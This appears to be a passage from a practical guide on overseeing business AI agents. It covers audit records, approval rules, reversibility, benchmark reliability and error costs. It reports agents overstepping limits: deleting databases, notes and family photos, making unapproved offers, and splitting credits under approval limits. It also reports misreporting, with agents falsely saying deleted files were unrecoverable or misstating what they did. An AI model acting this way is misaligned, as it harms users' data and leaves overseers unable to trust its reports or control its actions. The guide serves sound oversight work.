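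The action should be a few weeks old, so that nobody can answer from memory. The tester asks someone who didn't set up the agent to find out within an hour who authorized the action, what it changed and how to reverse it. For the disputed email, a good answer would be that the accounts manager made request 731, that the message promised payment for 440 boxes, and that the company should send the supplier a correction. "The agent did it" doesn't adequately explain who authorized the action. If the action changed a record, staff should try the reversal in a copy of the system, because people often assume a backup works and don't test it until they need it.

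One easy case proves little, so the exercise is worth repeating with an action taken by a helper agent, if there are any, and with an action from a time when two requests overlapped.

A separate test measures how long detection takes. A tester sets up a dummy supplier with an address the company controls, sends it a wrong answer from the agent's account, and waits for someone to notice. If nobody has noticed after 30 days, the manager should use at least 30 days as the detection time in the formula at the start of this section. At one bad action a day, the agent would take at least 30 bad actions before anyone noticed.

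If staff can't say who authorized an action or what it changed, the agent should go back to preparing drafts until someone fixes the records. If they can explain the action but can't reverse it, better records won't help, and a person needs to see actions of that kind before the agent takes them.

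## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An approval step makes the agent stop until a person agrees to a specific action. It suits actions that nobody can reverse, even if good records show why they happened. Each request also interrupts someone. If the supplier-query agent asked before each of its 200 daily actions, and a clerk spent one minute on each request, she would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals. The manufacturer therefore has to pick the few actions that are worth stopping for, and the best way to start is to work out which actions it could undo.

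### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

| Can the company undo it? | Common office actions | What undoing it takes | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Saving a draft, labelling an email, moving a file to a recycle bin, editing a document with version history | A few clicks, if someone notices before the history expires | None, but a clerk reads a sample |
| At a cost | Changing an order the supplier has seen, archiving hundreds of records, shutting down a server that has a tested backup | Staff time, fees, or the work done since the last backup | Above a set size |
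| No | Paying an outside account, sending a message, disclosing a price list, deleting data that has no separate backup | The company can only ask for the money back, apologise or rebuild | Whenever a mistake would be expensive |

Approval is worth the interruption when an action is both hard to undo and harmful if wrong, so not every email in the last row needs approval. Nobody can unsend a reply that gives the wrong status for an invoice, but a second email usually corrects the mistake.

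*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It adds that payments, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and outside messages can be treated differently, but someone should explicitly decide how to treat each one. An organisation that doesn't do this tends to end up with the software's default settings.

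Making an action reversible often takes less effort than having someone approve it. The mail server can hold outgoing messages for 15 minutes so that a clerk who spots a mistake can still stop the message. The accounts system can collect the day's credits and issue them at four o'clock, so the accounts manager reads one list instead of being interrupted thirty times.

### Deleted data that came back, and how

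Deletion can belong in any row of the table, depending on where the copies are. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer whose agent deleted the live DataTalks.Club site, was using Claude Code to update a new website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a small set-up mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to distinguish real systems from duplicates it was meant to clean up. It destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, helped Grigorev recover the data. His bill also seems to have risen, since he titled his own account *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

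Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code has settings that make it ask for approval first, but some programmers turn them off to save time. An approval step could have worked well here, because this kind of cloud software can list everything a command will remove before running it, and the list would have included the live database.

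William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, got his files back more easily. On 4 November 2026 he asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. The agent told him that nobody could restore the files, according to *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) in the Polish computer magazine PC Format. This was wrong, just as Replit's agent had been wrong about its own deletion. Baude restored everything from the version history in Dropbox, his file storage service. The agent could not reach that history, according to Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026). Nobody has published which model or interface Baude used, so it is unclear why the agent deleted anything.

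Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records his account that it instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent used terminal commands, which bypassed the Trash, and that the usual recovery tools failed. Apple support helped him recover the photos through an iCloud feature. If Davidov had been asked to approve only "delete temporary files", he would have had no reason to refuse.

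All three owners recovered their data because another company still had a copy. But PocketOS's hosting company had kept the backups in the same volume that the agent deleted. Cross also mentions an unverified report from September 2026 that a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 files and the version history stored beside them in 103 seconds. A deletion belongs in the first row of the table only if someone has already restored a file from the backup and the agent's account can't change that backup.

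### A deletion that passed the user's own check

An approval step can fail even when the person asks for evidence. In the iCloud case described earlier (the bug report about documents, not the Davidov photos), the agent checked its copies before deleting the originals, but the copies and the originals were both empty placeholders.

When Wang and colleagues recreated the case, Codex CLI and Claude Code lost the files every time, and GPT-5.6-luna lost them in 28 of 30 sessions. Checking the copies was sensible, and a person who read "All copies verified. Delete the originals?" would probably have approved the deletion.

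A better request would have included the size of the copies. Someone who expects several gigabytes of documents and sees a total of 0 bytes can tell that something is wrong without understanding placeholders.

### Can the agent decide when to ask?

Many people tell an agent to check with them before doing anything important. Agents that consulted the user did overstep less often in AuthorizationBench, but the instruction depends on agents recognising when to check. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well they do this.

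The benchmark has 156 short scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Ten models each judged every scenario five times.

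All ten models acted less often when an action was irreversible, but the drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points. Most of them acted about as often whether or not other people would see the result, which is worrying for an agent that sends email. However, each feature was tested in only three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 scenario pairs used to test stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

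Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

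The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. In the second test, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission. But real work resembles the second test more than the first, so a manager who asks an agent "Would you check with me before deleting this?" and gets a reassuring answer has learned little about what the agent will do.

People also don't always agree on when an agent should ask. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios and were unanimous on only 79. A manager who tells an agent to use its judgment therefore leaves it to guess whose standard to apply.

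Written rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Their only errors were six unnecessary questions. They also decided correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from retail customer service tasks.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier evidence that agents break explicit rules. This is probably because the policies in DelegationBench applied directly to the decision at hand, and the agents had little to gain by breaking them. A code freeze, by contrast, doesn't explicitly cover running tests, and the agents that broke a rule against messaging other workers couldn't finish their task without help. So it makes sense to write approval rules that need no interpretation, and to have software enforce them as well.

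### Three approval rules

The manufacturer could give its agents these rules:

1. Before you grant a credit of more than $200, stop. Show the supplier, the invoice, the amount and the total credited to that supplier this month. Wait for a yes from the accounts manager.
2. Never delete a record or file permanently. Archive it instead. Before you archive more than ten items for one task, show the full list and wait for a yes from the person who gave you the task.
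3. Before you send an attachment to anyone outside the company, show the file and the recipient's address. Wait for a yes from a clerk on the supplier desk.

If nobody answers, the agent should leave the action undone and continue with other work.

Each rule depends on something the agent can recognise in its own tool call, such as an amount or an attachment. A rule like "Ask before any significant action" would leave the agent to decide what is significant. A developer can also build the same conditions into the tools, so that the harness holds a $300 credit until the accounts manager responds, whether or not the agent asks.

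As with refunds, an agent could split a credit to stay under the $200 limit, so the tool should apply it to each supplier's monthly total. The rules also miss an email that promises a payment but has no attachment, which only the clerk who reads a sample of replies can catch.

The approver's answer also has to fit the question. In DelegationBench, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led the agent to act in 117 of 120 cases where it had asked a simple permission question. The same reply led to action in 65% of cases where the agent had offered an alternative, and in 33% where it had asked about timing. A "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Shall I archive these now, or wait until the invoices are paid?" The harness should present one action at a time, with buttons to approve or refuse it.

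### Approval by a perfect approver

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of requiring approval in some of their recreated incidents. A simulated user reviewed each action and approved only what the task had asked for. No model caused harm in any of its 27 sessions.

| Model | Sessions with harm, with approval | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 27 | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
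| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 27 | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 27 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 27 | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 of 27 | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

Requiring approval seems to have seriously hurt GPT-5.6-luna's ability to finish tasks. The researchers think the model probably waited at the confirmation step, or the simulated user declined a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approval than without, but this doesn't show that approval helps agents finish, because the two columns cover different sets of incidents. A company should check whether its own agent gets stuck at approval steps before relying on them.

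Finding no harm in 27 sessions per model is encouraging, but the true rate for any one model could still be as high as about 12%. A bigger problem is that the simulated user never got tired or hurried and always knew exactly what the task covered. The researchers also didn't try to disguise a harmful action to get it past the approver, although they did try this against other defences.

A human approver may also want the harmful step. Wang and colleagues traced 63 of 208 harmful sessions at least partly to what the task requested or the pressure in it. A person who asked for a harmful step would quite likely approve it.

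### How people approve in practice

Researchers studied the problem of supervising automated systems long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process leaves people with the jobs its designers could not automate. One of those jobs is watching for rare failures, which people do badly. They also lose practice at the work, so they are less able to step in when the machine fails. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) traces current research on supervising agents back to Bainbridge and to later studies of how well people keep track of automated systems and when they rely too much on them.

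The two habits that matter most for approval steps are approval fatigue, where people read requests less carefully as the number grows, and automation bias, where they tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people can review less well when requests are too frequent or they are short of time. An attacker may try to exploit both habits, for example by sending a reviewer a large number of requests or describing a harmful action in a harmless-sounding summary.

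Even a careful clerk can develop fatigue when approving the supplier-query agent's actions. If she has to approve all 200 of its daily actions and one is wrong, she would be right 99.5% of the time by approving everything without reading it. After a few weeks, most people would stop looking closely.

Approving an agent's actions properly is also harder than clicking a button. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, while following the agent's plan and remembering what it has already done. Current interfaces give little help with this.

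*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that, as people gain experience with the company's agents, they let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This could be sensible for work such as editing a document, where an interruption halfway through still saves most of the text. But being able to interrupt the agent doesn't replace approving a payment beforehand, because nobody can stop a transfer after the bank has made it.

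In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy more reliably affected how often people faced problematic actions than how well they could correct the ones they saw. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's corrections to the same degree. Participants' comments suggested that people stepped in when the screen made it clear that their judgment was needed.

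The sample is small, and people in a study may be more attentive than busy staff. Still, the result supports putting more effort into preventing bad actions than into catching them at the last moment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step. For example, a manager may approve "credit the supplier for the damaged boxes" and never see that the agent entered $4,000 instead of $400.

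### The Amazon outages

In March 2026 Amazon held a "deep dive" meeting after a series of outages on its website and app. The press and the company disagree about what part AI played. Nolan writes that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied that this was a regular weekly meeting and that only one of the incidents involved AI. It blamed that one on systems that had let an engineering team's mistake spread too far.

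The Financial Times also reported that an earlier AWS outage, in December, happened after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon attributed the outage to user error. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident in a simulated cloud system, and none of the models they tried reproduced the deletion. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the public reports contain very little about what the agent had seen before it acted.

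If the Financial Times is right, people had agreed to let Kiro make changes, but that didn't prevent the outage. If Amazon is right, the controls allowed a human mistake to do too much damage. In either case, narrower permissions or a limit on how far one change could spread would have helped more than another approval.

A company in this position would do better to require senior engineers' approval only for changes that could take down a shared system, and to rely on automatic tests for the rest. Senior engineers are the most likely to spot a subtle mistake, but their time is limited, and AI increases the amount of code waiting for them. In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior ones. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming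 to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Making senior engineers approve every change that AI helped to write could make this worse, because the same few people would have to review them all.

### What makes an approval step work

The approver should get few enough requests to read each one. If a manufacturer's rules send ten of its agent's 200 daily actions to a clerk, and one of the ten is wrong, she will refuse about one request a day, which gives her a reason to stay alert. Reviewing the ten requests at three minutes each takes half an hour a day, which her manager should count as part of her job.

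Each request should also show what the action will do, using figures that ordinary software has taken from the systems involved, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe it wrongly in the request. The table compares two requests for the earlier archiving task.

| Part of the request | Poor version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Clean up old supplier records? | Archive 300 supplier records |
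| Effect | Not shown | 12 of them have unpaid invoices, worth $48,000 in total |
| How to undo it | Not shown | Restore from the archive, until 30 June |
| Choices | OK | Approve all, leave out the 12, refuse |

The clerk can act on the useful version without knowing how the agent works. The option to leave out the 12 matters because having to accept or reject the whole request makes people more likely to approve it. Some software, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, already supports this kind of change. It offers both a simple confirmation and a mode that returns control to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead.

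An approval should apply only to the action the person was shown. If the agent then changes the list of records from 300 to 310, the software should require a new approval.

Approvers also need enough time to answer. Some systems treat silence as consent after a few minutes, so actions can go ahead without anyone's approval. If Baude's agent had needed approval to delete files, it should have waited until he came back from lunch, however long he took.

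Finally, a refusal has to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an approval step may only record a click without affecting what happens next, and that software can log a rejection while the action remains possible by another route. Its author tested a home-built approval queue for this, and it failed. The manufacturer can run the same test in a copy of its system by refusing a small credit, then checking in the accounts system whether the credit went through.

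A person's power to refuse depends partly on rank. A junior clerk may hesitate to block a request from the finance director's agent, even if the system lets her. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, criticises OpenAI for presenting the user as responsible for protecting against an agent's risks. An employer can make a similar mistake by making a clerk responsible for approvals when she has neither the time nor the standing to refuse. Her approval then gives the company someone to blame without preventing any harm.

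A manager can find out whether approvers are reading requests by planting a few wrong ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) explains why asking them isn't enough by separating how careful people feel from how carefully they behave and whether they find a planted defect. The manufacturer could mix five wrong requests, such as a credit to the wrong supplier, into a month's normal ones, with software that blocks them even if someone approves them. If the clerk approves four of the five, the approval step provides very little protection. Fewer requests or a clearer screen may help her more than a reminder to concentrate.

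### When a task needs too much approval

Constant approval sometimes means the company has set the limits badly. If a clerk has approved 300 credits in a row, all under $250 and all for boxes the warehouse recorded as damaged, a script could probably check those two conditions instead. Before relying on a script, the manager should plant a few wrong requests, because the clerk may have stopped reading them.

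In other cases, every request is different and the approver has to redo the job to judge it. Suppose a clerk takes 15 minutes to read the history of a supplier dispute and decide what to offer, then 5 minutes to write the reply. If an agent writes the reply, she still needs the 15 minutes, plus perhaps 2 to check the wording, so the agent saves 3 minutes out of 20. Its draft may also sway her before she has decided. The company should leave the decision and the reply to the clerk, and use the agent only to collect the documents.

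A task should also stay with a person when nobody suitable is free to approve its irreversible steps. An agent that prepares payments at two in the morning has to wait until the accounts manager arrives at nine. The delay does no harm unless the payments are urgent. In that case the company needs someone on duty who understands them, and that person can make the payments themselves.

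## Estimating reliability and the cost of errors

Approval steps take staff time and still let a few of an agent's mistakes through. Suppose the manufacturer wants an agent to match each invoice with its purchase order and delivery record and enter the amount to pay, and a clerk to check the result. The agent is worth using only if the total cost of running it, the clerk's time and the remaining errors is lower than the cost of having a person do the matching. The company therefore has to estimate how often the agent gets this task wrong and how much an error costs.

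### How errors build up over many steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds reliable, but matching an invoice may take 20 steps. If all 20 have to be right, and the chance of an error at each step doesn't depend on the others, the agent completes the task correctly with probability

*0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.*

With 95% of steps right, the figure is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so the agent would fail almost two tasks in three.

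Real tasks often break both conditions. An agent that types a wrong invoice number may get an error message and try again, so one wrong step needn't spoil the result. Errors also cause other errors. If the agent opens the wrong purchase order, the quantity, the price and the amount to pay will probably all be wrong. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), which tests agents that divide a company's revenue and costs among its software applications, therefore reports root failures separately from the failures they cause.

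When errors cluster like this, the formula overestimates how many tasks will fail. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps across 100 tasks and gets 20 steps wrong. Scattered at random, those errors would spoil about 18 tasks. If each first mistake leads to four more in the same task, they would spoil only 4. The formula can also underestimate failures, because an agent in a long session may lose an early instruction, as may have happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Measuring how often whole tasks come out right is safer.

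### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A company will give an agent the same kind of task thousands of times, so one successful demonstration is little evidence of reliability. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds in at least one of them. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily pick out the good attempt, such as code with automatic tests, but not an agent that emails suppliers, because the suppliers receive the bad attempts too.

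If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has a pass@3 of 100%, because any three attempts include a success. Its pass^3 is only 40%, because just 4 of the 10 possible groups of three leave out the failure.

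In 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt and succeeded on all eight attempts for about 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have succeeded on all eight for about 2% of tasks (0.61^8). The model must have got some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time.

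### What office benchmarks found in 2026

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic recent test of office work. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by another model. The 100 tasks are technically easy, and the hard part is knowing what to decide, promise or share. In one task, a network broadcast displaces a local television show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this correctly in all three attempts, but in two it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed.

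GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results overall. Of the 94 tasks with three graded attempts, it passed 50% every time, passed 34% some of the time and failed 16% every time. A company that wants to automate one task needs to know which of these groups the task belongs to, and can often find out by running it a few times.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks built from the procedures of an international payments company. An agent passes only if it reaches the goal without breaking a rule on the way. For example, if an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20, an agent that pays out all $60 fails, even if a refund later restores the balance. In four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the goal after breaching a cash reserve in this way. All four would have passed a check of the closing balance alone.

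*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gave 16 AI systems 555 tasks in areas such as sales, travel and customer support. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 41 business requests in simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack. Each request contained a trap. In one, the system rejects an update to a patient's record, and the agent has to tell the clinic that the update failed. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, most often a false claim about what the agent had done or what the records showed.

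| Source | Tasks | Best result on one attempt | Result on all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | 100 simulated working days | 68.2% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 50.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 50 requests to a payments company | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 40.0% for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 61.3% on one attempt. Claude Opus 5 had only one |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | 555 business tasks | 85.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 78.2% |
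| Sadon and colleagues | 41 requests with a trap | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | Not reported |

### Why these scores do not transfer to a given company

An agent's results in one kind of work are a poor guide to its results in another. In the tests by Sadon and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each committed violations in 22% of their runs overall. Claude Opus 5.5 committed them in 12 of 18 runs on refunds and order support and 3 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. GPT-6 Astra committed them in none of its 18 runs on refunds and order support and 12 of its 36 on confidential fields and planted documents. A company that chose between them by the overall rate could easily pick the wrong one for its work. The systems in *CRM-Agent-Bench* also varied by type of work, averaging 90% on onboarding and 56% on customer support.

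Benchmark designers also look for tasks that models fail, which makes benchmarks harder than ordinary work. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. An agent may therefore do better on routine invoices than its benchmark scores suggest, or worse if the company's records are disorganised.

An agent's reliability also depends on how much information it starts with. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 43% of the payment tasks when it had to question a simulated customer, and in 70% when the opening request contained everything the customer knew. The same model could therefore seem adequate to a company that takes requests through a detailed form but unfit to one that takes them by chat.

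In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and also reworded it in five ways. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years. The study covers only two benchmarks and none of the newest models, so it is better evidence that reliability can lag behind accuracy than that it still does.

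A benchmark counts a late report and a payment to the wrong supplier as one failure each. *READY or Not* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well. A company also needs to know what the failures would cost it.

### Agents compared with staff in live work

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers on its shopping site, Taobao. One group handled all their chats themselves, while the other supervised an agent on the standard chats and handled the rest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups on the same measures in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

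On the standard chats, the agent and its supervisors were 16.8% faster than staff alone. Customers were about as likely to return with the same problem within a week, but they rated the service 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Alibaba would have missed the lower ratings if it had measured only speed and repeat contacts. Supervisors' ratings on the chats they handled themselves rose by 0.091 points.

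The time saved came from the 35% of chats that the agent finished without help, which took 64.6% less time than staff took on similar chats. Chats that monitoring software passed to a person took longer than if a person had handled them from the start, by 19.1% for technical problems and 40.8% for frustrated customers. The frustrated customers were also more likely to come back.

The agent is more than two years old, and standard chats made up only 5.8% of the total, so these figures don't predict what a current agent would achieve. The design is still worth copying because it gave the agent and the staff the same kind of work and judged both by the same results.

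Few organisations test agents this carefully. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that 74% of deployed systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark. Many of these teams ran side-by-side comparisons or asked their own experts, which can reveal more about a company's own task than a public score does, so going without a benchmark isn't necessarily careless.

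### What a task costs once errors are included

The manufacturer can combine its estimates in one formula:

*cost per task = agent cost + checking cost + error rate × (share caught × cost of a caught error + share missed × cost of a missed error)*

The table gives invented figures for matching one invoice.

| Part of the formula | Figure | Where the company can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cost | $0.40 | The vendor's bill, divided by the number of tasks |
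| Checking cost | $1.00 | Two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour |
| Error rate | 2% | A trial on past invoices |
| Share caught | 80% | Wrong results planted among the clerk's normal ones |
| Cost of a caught error | $10 | Twenty minutes to redo the work |
| Cost of a missed error | $300 | Past mistakes, including overpayments the company never recovered |

The cost per invoice is then

*$0.40 + $1.00 + 0.02 × (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $300) = $2.76.*

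If a person costs $4.00 per invoice, including that person's own errors, the agent saves $1.24. It stops paying for itself when a missed error costs more than $610, because

*$1.40 + 0.02 × (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $610) = $4.00.*

With a missed error at $300, the agent also stops paying if its error rate exceeds about 3.8%.

Comparisons of agents with people often leave out most of this formula. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) put the average cost of a task at $24.79 for a person and $0.94 or $2.39 for an agent, depending on the model. The agents' costs exclude checking their work and dealing with their mistakes, though the study notes that people may still need to check the work. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends reporting the cost of a solved task together with the success rate and the cost of failure.

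The clerk's check costs more than twice as much as the agent, but on these figures it saves money as long as the error rate is above about 0.4%. Without it, every error goes through and an invoice costs $0.40 + 0.02 × $300 = $6.40. Even if a better model halved the error rate, an unchecked invoice would cost $3.40, which is more than a checked invoice cost with the old model.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this temptation will grow as agents become cheaper to run and expert checking becomes more expensive. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how workers use AI, concludes that a more capable system does not necessarily improve the quality of work, because it may change how workers delegate and check. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore remeasure the share of errors caught.

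### How a rare disaster changes the result

Now suppose the agent's account can also change suppliers' bank details. Once in 100,000 invoices, the agent makes a wrong change that nobody catches, and the company loses $500,000. This adds

*$500,000 / 100,000 = $5.00*

to the average cost of each invoice. The total rises to $7.76, and the person is now much cheaper.

The company would probably not notice the problem in its accounts. If it handles 20,000 invoices a year, the chance of a disaster in a given year is about 18%. In roughly four years out of five, the manager would see only a saving of about $25,000 and might well give the agent more to do. The average also understates the danger to a small company that could not survive losing $500,000 at once.

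Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

### What a clean trial can rule out

An agent that never fails in a trial can still have a failure rate above zero. If it completes n independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

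| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Wang and colleagues, who recreated reported incidents, use a slightly different method and get similar results. They calculate that the rate of harm could still be as high as about 20% after 15 sessions without harm, and about 11% after 30.

To show that the bank-details disaster happens less than once in 100,000 invoices, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 runs without one. At 20,000 invoices a year, that would take 15 years. Running them in a copy of the system would be faster, but at $0.40 each they would cost $120,000, and the copy would have to include whatever unusual circumstances trigger the mistake. Even that trial would not show that the agent saves money overall, because it saves only $1.24 per invoice, and one disaster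 in every 200,000 invoices would cost more than that.

No affordable trial can measure such a risk, so the company has to remove it by limiting the agent's access. If the accounts system blocks the agent's account from changing bank details, the $5.00 is eliminated and the cost returns to $2.76. A tester can confirm the block in a few minutes because the rule, unlike a model's choices, doesn't vary from run to run.

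### How to run a trial

A trial measures ordinary errors well because they are frequent enough to count. The manufacturer should draw its test cases at random from last year's invoices, so that awkward invoices appear as often as they do in real work. The agent should work in a copy of the accounts system that can't send mail or move money.

Someone also has to remove the original results from that copy, or the agent may find the answer instead of working it out. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, telling an agent not to read old answers didn't reliably stop it.

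Experienced staff should then grade the agent's results and the original clerks' results together, without knowing which is which. The clerks' results can't serve as the answer key, because some will be wrong. Even published benchmarks contain such mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them. When the agent and the clerk disagree, the graders should check the invoice.

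The graders need written criteria, agreed before the trial. Sadon and colleagues changed some of their grading rules after seeing the first results, and the violation rate of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 17% to 22%. The criteria should cover both whether the agent completed the task and whether it stayed within its limits, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents often complete a task but exceed their limits. The criteria should also specify how to count a refusal. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates in Sadon and colleagues' tests, at 23%, but it completed only a quarter of its tasks correctly.

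Using another model as the grader saves time, but that model needs the same criteria. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its working day well, without giving them the criteria. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In some cases the grader described the unapproved offer to the advertiser and endorsed it.

The number of invoices to test depends on how close the agent's error rate is to the 3.8% limit, above which it costs more than a person. Suppose it gets 4 of 200 wrong. The observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.8% and 5%, and at 5% the agent costs $4.80 per invoice. With 10 errors in 500, the upper end falls to 3.6%, just under the limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports the same relationship in simulations, where it took fewer expert evaluations to support automating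 a given share of the work when the AI system's error rate was lower.

Each invoice should go through the agent several times to show whether its answers are consistent. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) ran every question three times with each of two model set-ups, and advises discarding batches spoiled by technical faults, such as failed logins, before judging quality. Repeated runs don't replace new cases, however. Three runs on each of 100 invoices are weaker evidence than one run on each of 300, because the agent tends to fail on the same invoices each time. Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of ways to check agents' work, found errors that every run shared.

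A trial on past invoices can't show how suppliers would react to the agent, because nobody in the copy will answer if it writes to ask about a missing delivery note. For work that depends on such exchanges, the company can follow the trial with a small, supervised live comparison that assigns cases at random to the agent or to staff, much as Alibaba did.

The company should repeat the trial whenever the model changes, even if the vendor calls the new version an improvement. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept running an old model alongside its replacement because newer models could break an agent that worked. In tests by Sadon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had a violation rate of 51%, compared with 48% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the newer model did no better. A repeat costs much less than the first trial because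 the cases and criteria already exist. Wang and colleagues can test a new model on all their rebuilt incidents for between $0.54 and $47.

### People make mistakes too

It would be unfair to reject an agent for getting 2% of invoices wrong if clerks get 3% of the same invoices wrong. Barres and colleagues had professionals do some of the same simulated working days as the agents. Those working without AI met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed only 6.2% of the days. But they were new to the company, and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time, so an experienced employee in a familiar job would surely do better.

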